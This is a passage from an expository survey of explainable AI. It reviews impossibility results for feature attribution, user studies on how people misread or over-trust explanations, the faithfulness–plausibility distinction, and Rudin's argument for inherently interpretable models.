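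The theorem concerns questions about what would happen if one feature changed slightly, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. Suppose two lending models take income as their only input, and the baseline is an applicant who earns £20,000. Both models give the baseline applicant a 0.2 chance of approval and an applicant who earns £50,000 a 0.6 chance. In the first model the chance rises steadily with income, while in the second it reaches 0.8 at £40,000 and then falls. Any complete method gives the second applicant's income a score of 0.4 in both models, but earning slightly more would raise that applicant's chance in the first model and lower it in the second.

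Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, for any two different behaviours near the case, two models exist that behave in those ways but have the same score for the feature. A user who sees only the scores can't tell them apart. The user's guaranteed success rates at identifying the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

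This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about every model, and it doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. The score of 0.4 is the correct difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat it as a prediction of what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values (which SHAP estimates) near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The values alone don't justify that conclusion.

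The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. They tested whether someone could use the explanations to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing on both tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

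*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, and a stable one stays the same across equally good models. In the town where income and postcode go together, one accurate model may rely mainly on income and another mainly on postcode. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, so it can't be stable. The proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer.

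The result matters most to someone who regularly retrains a model and expects its explanations to stay the same. There is no conflict for a single fixed model.

### Choosing a test

Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness, and in 2026 Song and colleagues described the choice between the existing ones as contentious. The tests above can expose a bad explanation, but passing one is weak evidence that an explanation is good. A developer can check in an afternoon whether a heat map depends on the model at all by scrambling the model's weights. Retraining is better suited to finding out which features in a dataset carry information. To learn which features a particular model uses, it is better to leave the model unchanged and make realistic changes to its inputs.

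Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing the question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model many times. If a doctor wants to know whether the model would still predict flu without the headache, she can remove the headache from the record and run the model again. This gives an exact answer for that patient without any attribution method. Broader questions would need many runs, and someone would have to choose which changes to test and condense the results into something the doctor can read.

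## What people understand and what merely convinces them

Whether an explanation is intelligible depends on who reads it and what they need it for. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for flu may need only LIME's list of symptoms, while a statistician looking for faults in the same model also needs to know which neighbourhood the list describes. The patient might understand neither the list nor the neighbourhood.

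Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that interpretability can't be measured directly. A designer can change the number of features or show the model's weights, and a researcher can then measure whether people predict the model's output, follow its advice or notice its mistakes. A change that helps with one of these may not help with another.

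*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) separates users' satisfaction with an explanation from their understanding of the system and from how well they and the system perform together. It cites a study of a simulated diagnosis system where explanations of single decisions raised people's immediate satisfaction, while explanations of how the system generally works affected their final judgements of understanding.

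### Size, simulatability and levels of evaluation

An explanation's size is the easiest thing to measure, and both TREPAN and LIME limit it. But it isn't always clear what to count. ProtoTree, an image classifier designed to be inherently interpretable, identifies birds by checking whether an image contains patches like those in its training images. The whole tree has 511 of these checks, but it applies at most ten to any one image. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found in pilot studies for *HIVE* that even this was too much for people, so they asked participants to work through only the last two.

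In 2016 Zachary Lipton distinguished three ways in which a model can be transparent. It is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has a meaning of its own. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably finds the best solution. A linear model with 10,000 weights on ordinary words may be decomposable, but it is too large for anyone to simulate. A proof about its training might reassure a statistician but would not help a doctor treating a patient.

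Researchers now usually define simulatability by how well people perform a task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. People can do well at either task without keeping the whole model in mind.

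Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation for explanations in 2017. The most demanding tests explanations with real users doing their real task, such as doctors treating patients. A less demanding level gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. The least demanding uses no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. A proxy is worth using only if studies with people have shown that it correlates with understanding.

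### Contrast and selection

Tim Miller's 2019 survey of the social sciences describes how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive, because someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* illustrates this with "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This answers why he drank at all, but not why he chose water instead of tea. A doctor may likewise want to know why the model predicts flu and not a cold. LIME could give headache a large weight, but that wouldn't help the doctor, because people with colds have headaches too.

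Explanations between people are also selective. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, give the example of someone who says that eating less beef helps the climate because cattle emit methane. Most listeners would accept this, although it leaves out deforestation. People tend to select causes that are recent, surprising, intentional or immoral. LIME instead keeps the features that best reproduce the model's output. If fever has the largest weight, a colleague explaining the prediction might leave fever out as too obvious to mention, which would mislead a reader who wanted to know how the model ranks the symptoms.

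An explanation can help people without describing how anyone reached the answer. To explain why 12 divided by 4 is 3, Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest cutting a pizza into 12 pieces and sharing them among four people. Someone who gives this explanation probably didn't think of a pizza when doing the sum. The explanation is fine in a lesson on division but would be misleading as a report of how a calculator works.

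Miller's findings describe what people expect from an explanation, but an explanation that meets those expectations may still teach them little. Mueller and colleagues mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand complex systems better than they do. More explanatory material may strengthen people's trust without adding to their understanding. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues report Miller's conclusion that referring to probabilities usually doesn't help. This is a difficulty for LIME, because its weights are changes in a probability.

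### Visible weights and unnoticed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested two things that designers expect to make a model easier to understand, a small number of features and visible weights. In four experiments, about 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices using a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions. Participants who saw the weights saw the model itself, so their explanation was completely faithful.

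In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box were in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have made better estimates by following it more closely.

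The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights priced this apartment closer to the model's inflated figure than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, gave the same result.

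In the third experiment, 999 people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there would be a model. Seeing the model's weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants about unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model. With the warning, the difference disappeared for one unusual apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the other (p = 0.10).

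They attribute the harm to information overload. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing apartments, which fits that account. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are easy to take in. People may instead have accepted the high price because they could see how the model had arrived at it. A warning would help in either case.

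The researchers were experts looking for a flaw, and the displayed weights helped them spot the large value for bathrooms and choose the unusual apartments to exploit it. The same display hindered laypeople who were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, so the harm may not carry over to, say, doctors making diagnoses. They do show that people can predict a model well and still miss its mistakes.

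### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that simulation tests can easily go wrong. An explanation may give away the output it is meant to help people predict. LIME's display, for example, includes the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, people can predict its outputs well by working out the correct answer themselves. Researchers also need to know how well people predict the model without explanations.

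Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course could predict models' outputs with and without explanations. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used census data to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000. The models were wrong in half of the test cases. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered case, first without and then with an explanation of the model's output for the original case.

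They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The composite method combines LIME and the other three. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct predictions after students saw explanations, and their average rating of the explanations from 1 to 7. The first two columns of results divide the responses by type of data, and the next two divide the same responses by type of test.

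| Method | Reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating, reviews | Rating, census data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

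Of these changes, only LIME's on census data (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. Each combination of method and data had only about four test sessions, so the margins of error were around ten percentage points, and the study could have missed moderate benefits. Some of the improvement may also have come from participants seeing the same cases twice.

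People rated whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", but their ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. The prototype method had the lowest rating on census data but the largest gain on the counterfactual test. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be a small relationship or none.

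One review shows why a failure in such a test can be hard to interpret. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME's explanation of the original listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, and a starting value of 0.91. A student who understood this perfectly would expect the altered review to stay positive. The explanation was easy enough to follow but not faithful to the model's behaviour on the altered text.

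Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, obtained a more encouraging result with explanations written by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They used 50 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, each with seven altered versions. For example, one alteration changed "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants saw the model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the altered one, first without its explanation and then with it.

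Hong and Roth found that the explanations helped people predict the model's answers to altered questions, though the benefit depended on how the question was altered. They found the same when they used language models instead of human participants, a common substitution because studies with people are hard to scale up. An explanation could help here just by revealing the speed the model attributes to a cheetah, even if it leaves out something else that influenced the answer.

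### Data scientists and over-trust

People who work with models can misread explanations too. In 2020 Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes and a tool for understanding it. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can inspect each curve. Kaur and colleagues had planted faults of the kind that data scientists often meet.

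For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, which caused a spike in the predictions at that age. Four of the 11 noticed the problem. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. The study had no group without a tool, so these numbers don't measure how much the tools helped.

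Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with a tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying a model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when Kaur and colleagues had altered the explanations to make no sense. This was less common among more experienced participants.

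### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the reader. The distinction isn't always clear, because Herman treats simplification as a form of persuasion but also allows a size limit to be part of an explanation's form. The same ten-level decision tree is then descriptive if someone sets the limit in advance, but persuasive if they grow 40 levels and cut off 30.

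People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. Herman warns that if those expectations are wrong, a method may do better in user studies by matching them than by describing the model accurately. Researchers publish the methods that do best and others build on them, so the bias grows.

One of Herman's remedies is to include the reader's expectations in the calculation, so that a designer can control their influence. The method would minimise its error as an imitation of the model plus the penalty

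C × Σ (the user's expectation for case *i* − the explanation's output for case *i*)²,

where C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.6 probability of flu and the doctor expects 0.9. With C = 0, the best explanation for this one case outputs 0.6. With C = 0.5, it outputs 0.7, because that minimises (*e* − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (*e* − 0.9)². The doctor will find 0.7 easier to accept, but it misreports the model by 0.1. The designer at least knows how much fidelity the explanation has lost.

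Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If the explanation cites earlier convictions when the prediction really depended on the defendant's address, the judge has no reason to question it, and the defence lawyer will waste time disputing the convictions. An explanation that made no sense might have led someone to question it.

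A faithful explanation should be unconvincing when the model reasons badly. When a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow in the background. This explanation was useful because it was easy to understand and showed that the model had a bad reason for its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because readers want to understand a decision, right or wrong, but a system designed to be plausible is built to persuade them that the decision is right.

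To measure how often people are convinced when they shouldn't be, Kim and colleagues showed nearly 1,000 participants the predictions of image classifiers with explanations from four methods. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but no class name, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the explanations that convinced people may well have been faithful, since a model can make a mistake for a reason that looks sensible.

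Participants liked having explanations all the same. They would switch to a model without them only if its accuracy was 6.2% to 10.9% higher.

### Better decisions from meaningless highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its highlights are useful without being at all faithful. Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 80. With the highlighting, she accepts the 80 answers that come with sensible-looking words, but distrusts the 20 that come with punctuation and answers those questions herself. If she gets half of them right, she scores 90. If she realises that highlighted punctuation always means a mistake, she can reverse those answers and score 100.

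Users can tell from the highlighting whether the answer is right, but not why the model gave it. Any highlighted word that did influence the model was highlighted by chance. An erasure test could reveal this, because deleting the highlighted words would, on average, affect the output no more than deleting other words of the same kind.

Nobody would build this system, since anyone who knew when the model was wrong could correct it. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausibility and accuracy will improve users' decisions. A real method might produce scattered, odd-looking highlights when the model is unsure, and unsure answers are more likely to be wrong. Researchers could check this by showing another group only the model's confidence in each answer. If that group did just as well, the highlighted words may have contributed nothing beyond a signal of the model's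 confidence.

A carelessly designed simulation test would also give this highlighting a high score. Suppose the user sees the question and the highlighting but not the model's answer. If she knows that the right answer is "yes" and sees highlighted commas, she can infer that the model was wrong and answered "no". She would predict every output correctly, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

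Hase and Bansal's design prevents this. In their forward test, the new cases come without explanations. In the counterfactual test, users already know the correct answer and the model's output for the original case, so they would learn nothing new from the commas.

### Whether people can judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, and the user studies support them when that judgement is an opinion. Students' ratings didn't predict which explanations would help them, and some data scientists were willing to use a model whose explanations made no sense.

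Studies with people can still provide evidence about faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe one that can. Some explanations can't be run as models, so researchers can't directly compare their outputs with the original model's. Instead, a person can read the explanation and predict what the model will do, and researchers can compare those predictions with the model's real outputs. The person's job is to turn the explanation into predictions, as the linear surrogate does in LIME, rather than to give an opinion of the explanation.

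Such a test measures the explanation and the reader together. If explanations improve people's predictions for new or altered cases, and the researchers have ruled out practice and giveaways, they must contain some true information about the model's behaviour that people can use. If predictions don't improve, the explanation may be false or the reader may not have understood it. As with the two multiplying programs, even perfect predictions wouldn't show how the model works.

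To test whether readers notice a false explanation, researchers also need human participants. The researchers must know that the explanation is false, as Kaur and colleagues did because they had altered theirs.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

A reader can draw a false conclusion from a true explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes how this happens using two ideas from Miller. Causal attribution means identifying what led to what. Social attribution means reading intentions into behaviour, as people did in a 1944 experiment when they attributed emotions and aims to moving shapes. Someone who sees highlighted words in a review may assume that the model first picked them out as a summary and then based its decision on them, or that it decided first and then looked for evidence.

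Either assumption can be wrong for two-part models like those DeYoung and colleagues tested, where the predictor receives only the words that the selector chose. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two such models classifying a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights a reasonable summary and the other highlights only the word "nice". Both predictors received only the highlighted words, but the selector that chose "nice" must have already classified the review as positive, and the highlight doesn't show why.

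A more worrying example of theirs is the movie review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector treats the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but has learned from human examples to highlight words like "disappointed". The predictor then classifies the review as negative based on "disappointed". To a reader, this looks like an innocent mistake about one word, but the real cause was prejudice.

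They also tested whether the pattern of highlighting alone could reveal a model's decisions, by training another network to guess them from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words. For one of the models, the new network was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles in four classes, where chance is 25%. The selector could therefore be passing on its decision through the pattern, though the result doesn't prove that the predictor uses that information.

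Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first makes its decision from the full text, then a selector chooses some words, and a final check confirms that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. In the "not bad" example, the model classifies the full review as positive. "Not" alone scores 0.4 and "bad" alone scores 0.1, both negative, so a highlight passes only if it contains both words. A reader can correctly take that highlight as evidence for the decision.

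"Nice" would still pass the check for the book holder if the model classifies that word alone as positive. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights can pass and suggest choosing those that show why the model chose one class over another, in line with Miller's finding about contrast. They also list eight things that a reader might take a highlight to mean, from "supportive of the decision" to no explanation at all. To find out which of these a judge or a doctor has in mind, a designer will have to ask them.

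## Whether one explanation can be both faithful and intelligible

Many researchers think that an explanation can become easier to understand only by becoming less faithful. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model is too complex for anyone to follow.
2. An explanation that people can follow must therefore be simpler than the model.
3. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out.
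4. An explanation that leaves something out is less faithful.

If all four are true, intelligibility always costs some faithfulness.

The first premise is easy to accept for large networks. ResNet, a popular image classifier, uses about 50 million learned parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018). Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, conclude that a complete trace of such a prediction would be far too complex to understand, and that any simplification would make it less faithful.

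Neither paper recommends a single compromise between faithfulness and intelligibility. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. They want systems to offer more detail to readers who will accept a harder explanation, and researchers to compare methods along the whole range from simplest to most complete. The "not bad" example gives three points on such a range, since the loss falls from about 0.076 with one word to 0.064 with two and to zero with an interaction term.

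Weld and Bansal propose letting users ask follow-up questions about an explanation. In a dialogue they invented, a network labels a photograph "fish", and LIME's explanation makes the user suspect that the network is relying on the background. She asks which training images most influenced the prediction and sees that they contain sea anemones, but also clownfish. She then removes the background from the photograph and runs the network again.

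The last step is the most informative because its answer comes from the network itself. The earlier answers are simplifications too, and the user has to decide when she has seen enough. Weld and Bansal want people to continue until they are satisfied with their understanding, but people may be satisfied too soon. Their paper cites the psychologist Lombrozo's finding that people preferred single-clause explanations to longer ones, even when the longer ones were more probable.

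The second premise is also less secure than it looks, because a model can be too large to follow as a whole and still have a short, exact explanation for each case. For example, a decision tree with 1,024 end points may ask only ten questions about each patient. Those questions and their answers fully describe what the tree did for that patient, because it used none of its other branches. Similarly, anyone can look up one word's weight in a huge linear model and see how deleting that word would change the output. Neural networks rarely allow such short, exact explanations, because a large share of their parameters takes part in every prediction. Whether the two requirements conflict therefore depends on how the model is built as well as on its size.

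### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. For decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment, she wants developers to build inherently interpretable models instead.

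Her argument works for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but not for an account of one prediction. The ten answers from the decision tree are entirely true of one patient, even though they couldn't replace the tree.

Rudin also objects that people can't trust an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10%. Actual agreement may be even lower, since Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests in which the best feature-attribution method only approached 85%. A user can detect these disagreements by running both models on her case, but it is harder to notice when the two agree for different reasons.

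In Rudin's example, a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A surrogate could match many of its predictions with a rule about race, wrongly suggesting that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with the risk-scoring algorithm COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin says COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

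Her alternative is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

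A judge can see at once that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 30-year-old with three prior offences, and can ask whether that is reasonable. The judge can also see that the list doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is. COMPAS doesn't either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

CORELS chooses the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

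With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. LIME's formula also adds a measure of error to a measure of complexity, but LIME measures error against the black box's outputs, while CORELS measures it against actual outcomes. If the rule list is too short, its predictions get worse, but it is still a perfectly faithful account of itself. In Rudin's approach, simplicity can therefore reduce accuracy but not faithfulness, and she has to show that the loss of accuracy is small.

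### How much accuracy simple models lose

On the Broward County data, the rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. This is only weak evidence that a simple model can match a complex one. The COMPAS formula is secret, but experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if its owner published it.

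Rudin's other examples are more relevant. She cites two studies, one of which she co-wrote, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that black boxes had no advantage on the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve their predictions by much more.

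There is also evidence from outside her group. Weld and Bansal describe work by Caruana and colleagues on models that add up a curve for each feature and a term for certain pairs of features. With a moderate number of meaningful features, these models performed about as well as random forests and neural networks. One of them, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, probably because patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. A doctor who reads the asthma curve can spot the problem and set that part of the model to zero.

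Rudin suggests a general reason why accurate simple models might exist. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large and varied set probably includes some simple ones. The income and postcode models in the hypothetical lenders' town form a small Rashomon set.

She presents this as a conjecture. It fits the results on reoffending, credit and the electrical grid, but people had already prepared meaningful features for all of those problems. Also, a large set of accurate models needn't contain a simple one. A developer could train a thousand networks from different random starting points and get a thousand equally accurate models that nobody can read.

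Rudin's proposal helps people who haven't yet chosen a model, but a simple model, even an accurate one, doesn't explain the black box. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases. If a bank has already used a neural network to refuse someone a loan, an equally accurate rule list might have approved her, and its rules don't explain the network's refusal.

### Replies to Rudin

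Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Researchers had described attention this way before experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations from supposedly interpretable models to pass the same tests as post-hoc ones.

A model that consists of three rules clearly meets both requirements, because anyone can apply the rules by hand and get the model's answer. It is less clear whether the networks Rudin recommends for images do. To identify a bird, they compare parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, and says that the comparisons are the model's actual computation. But the final layer makes these comparisons using the output of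 an ordinary deep network. A person who sees two similar heads may assume that the network matched their shape when it matched their colour.

The other reply is that simple models can't do some of the tasks people use black boxes for. Weld and Bansal wrote in 2018 that interpretable models did not perform nearly as well as deep networks on text, sound, images and video, which may have millions of features. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, adds that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks in tasks such as translation and visual recognition. The systems that now write text and computer code are much larger than those networks, and no rule list performs nearly as well as they do.

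Rudin's claim is narrower than this reply implies. She says that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data are well organised and the features meaningful, and that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. She suggests that governments could require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least show how often companies give up intelligibility for no gain in accuracy.

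### When an omission misleads

For systems that have no simple replacement, the argument for a conflict depends on its fourth premise. The lending model described earlier checks for a guarantor only if the applicant earns less than £40,000. When someone who earns £60,000 asks why the model approved her, the lender says that her income is above the threshold. This answer leaves out the rule about guarantors, but it is faithful because that rule played no part in her approval. When she then asks what would happen if her income fell to £35,000, the same omission would be misleading. How faithful an explanation needs to be in each respect depends on the question it answers.

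Fleisher uses a similar idea to defend post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalisation objection, that methods like LIME can't provide real understanding because the surrogate works differently from the black box and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher replies that scientists gain understanding from idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe. He concludes that a surrogate can provide understanding without perfect fidelity and without computing anything similar to the original algorithm.

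The ideal gas law is a standard example. It treats the particles of a gas as if they didn't interact, which is false. A more accurate equation is

PV = nRT × (1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …),

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. B, C and the later coefficients account for interactions between particles. In a thin gas, n/V is small, so the terms that contain it almost vanish and leave the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The shorter equation is less accurate, but it makes clear that interactions hardly matter under these conditions. At high pressure they do matter, and physicists use a different law.

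Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption, which was later dropped, placed too much of the blame on farms and so distorted the comparison people wanted to make between the two sources.

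Sullivan draws the distinction using the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of idealisation, in which a good idealisation keeps whatever makes a difference to the result and distorts only what doesn't. An explanation can therefore misrepresent parts of a model and still be right about the parts that matter to the reader, which answers Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong.

The defence works only for explanations that meet this condition. Physicists can confirm by calculation that the terms they leave out are small, but a developer who uses LIME usually has no such check. LIME can drop a feature that the model uses, as it did when Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width, and so conceal something that made a difference. Fleisher regards feature attribution as an idealisation that picks out what made a difference, but Sullivan found that leading attribution methods often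 fail to do so. She found similar failures in counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

Readers also need to know where an idealisation stops working. A physicist knows not to use the ideal gas law at high pressure, but a doctor reading a list of symptoms can't tell which similar patients it applies to. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase people's trust by giving them a simplified description whose limitations they can't understand. A lender could make the limitation clear by adding one sentence: "This reason applies only while your income is at least £40,000."

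### Readable stories about fake reviews

A reader may be unable to use even a short explanation if its terms mean nothing to her. Weld and Bansal point out that a network may depend on textures that people cannot describe well. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with classifiers that detect fake product reviews. Real and fake reviews use much the same words, so the words a classifier relies on may seem arbitrary to a shopper.

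The researchers asked ten people to judge reviews while thinking aloud. The participants trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions and repeated recommendations to buy. The researchers put these signs into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its answer in those terms. They then used a second set of instructions to have ChatGPT rewrite the explanation to be convincing and easy to understand, without showing it the review again.

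One review called the product a Christmas present for a daughter and also a birthday present for a son. ChatGPT's explanation cited this contradiction, the generic praise and the awkward grammar. The alternative explanation showed the review with words highlighted in red or green. The highlighting came from a different classifier and a method that traces the classifier's output back through the network to individual words.

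In the main study, 166 people compared the two kinds of explanation for six reviews on a scale from −2 (the highlighting was much better) to +2 (the written explanation was much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

People clearly preferred the written explanations, but the first five ratings are hardly separate findings. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of 0.99, so people may have given the explanation they liked high marks throughout. The study did not measure how well they could predict the classifier's output or whether the explanations improved their decisions.

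Naveed and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma in which faithful explanations may be useless to readers, while readable ones may have little connection with what the model did. They propose judging an explanation both by whether it makes the model's decision procedure clear and checkable, and by whether it links the decision to evidence the reader can assess. Some participants wanted the two formats combined, such as highlighted words with short notes on why they mattered.

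The experiment doesn't show that making an explanation more readable makes it less faithful. The two kinds of explanation came from different models, and the researchers didn't test the faithfulness of either. They say their instructions to ChatGPT were not meant to reproduce a classifier's internal logic. Yet to measure understandability, they asked participants, among other questions, which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, and the average understandability score strongly favoured the written explanations. Participants may have been reporting only how clear the reasons sounded.

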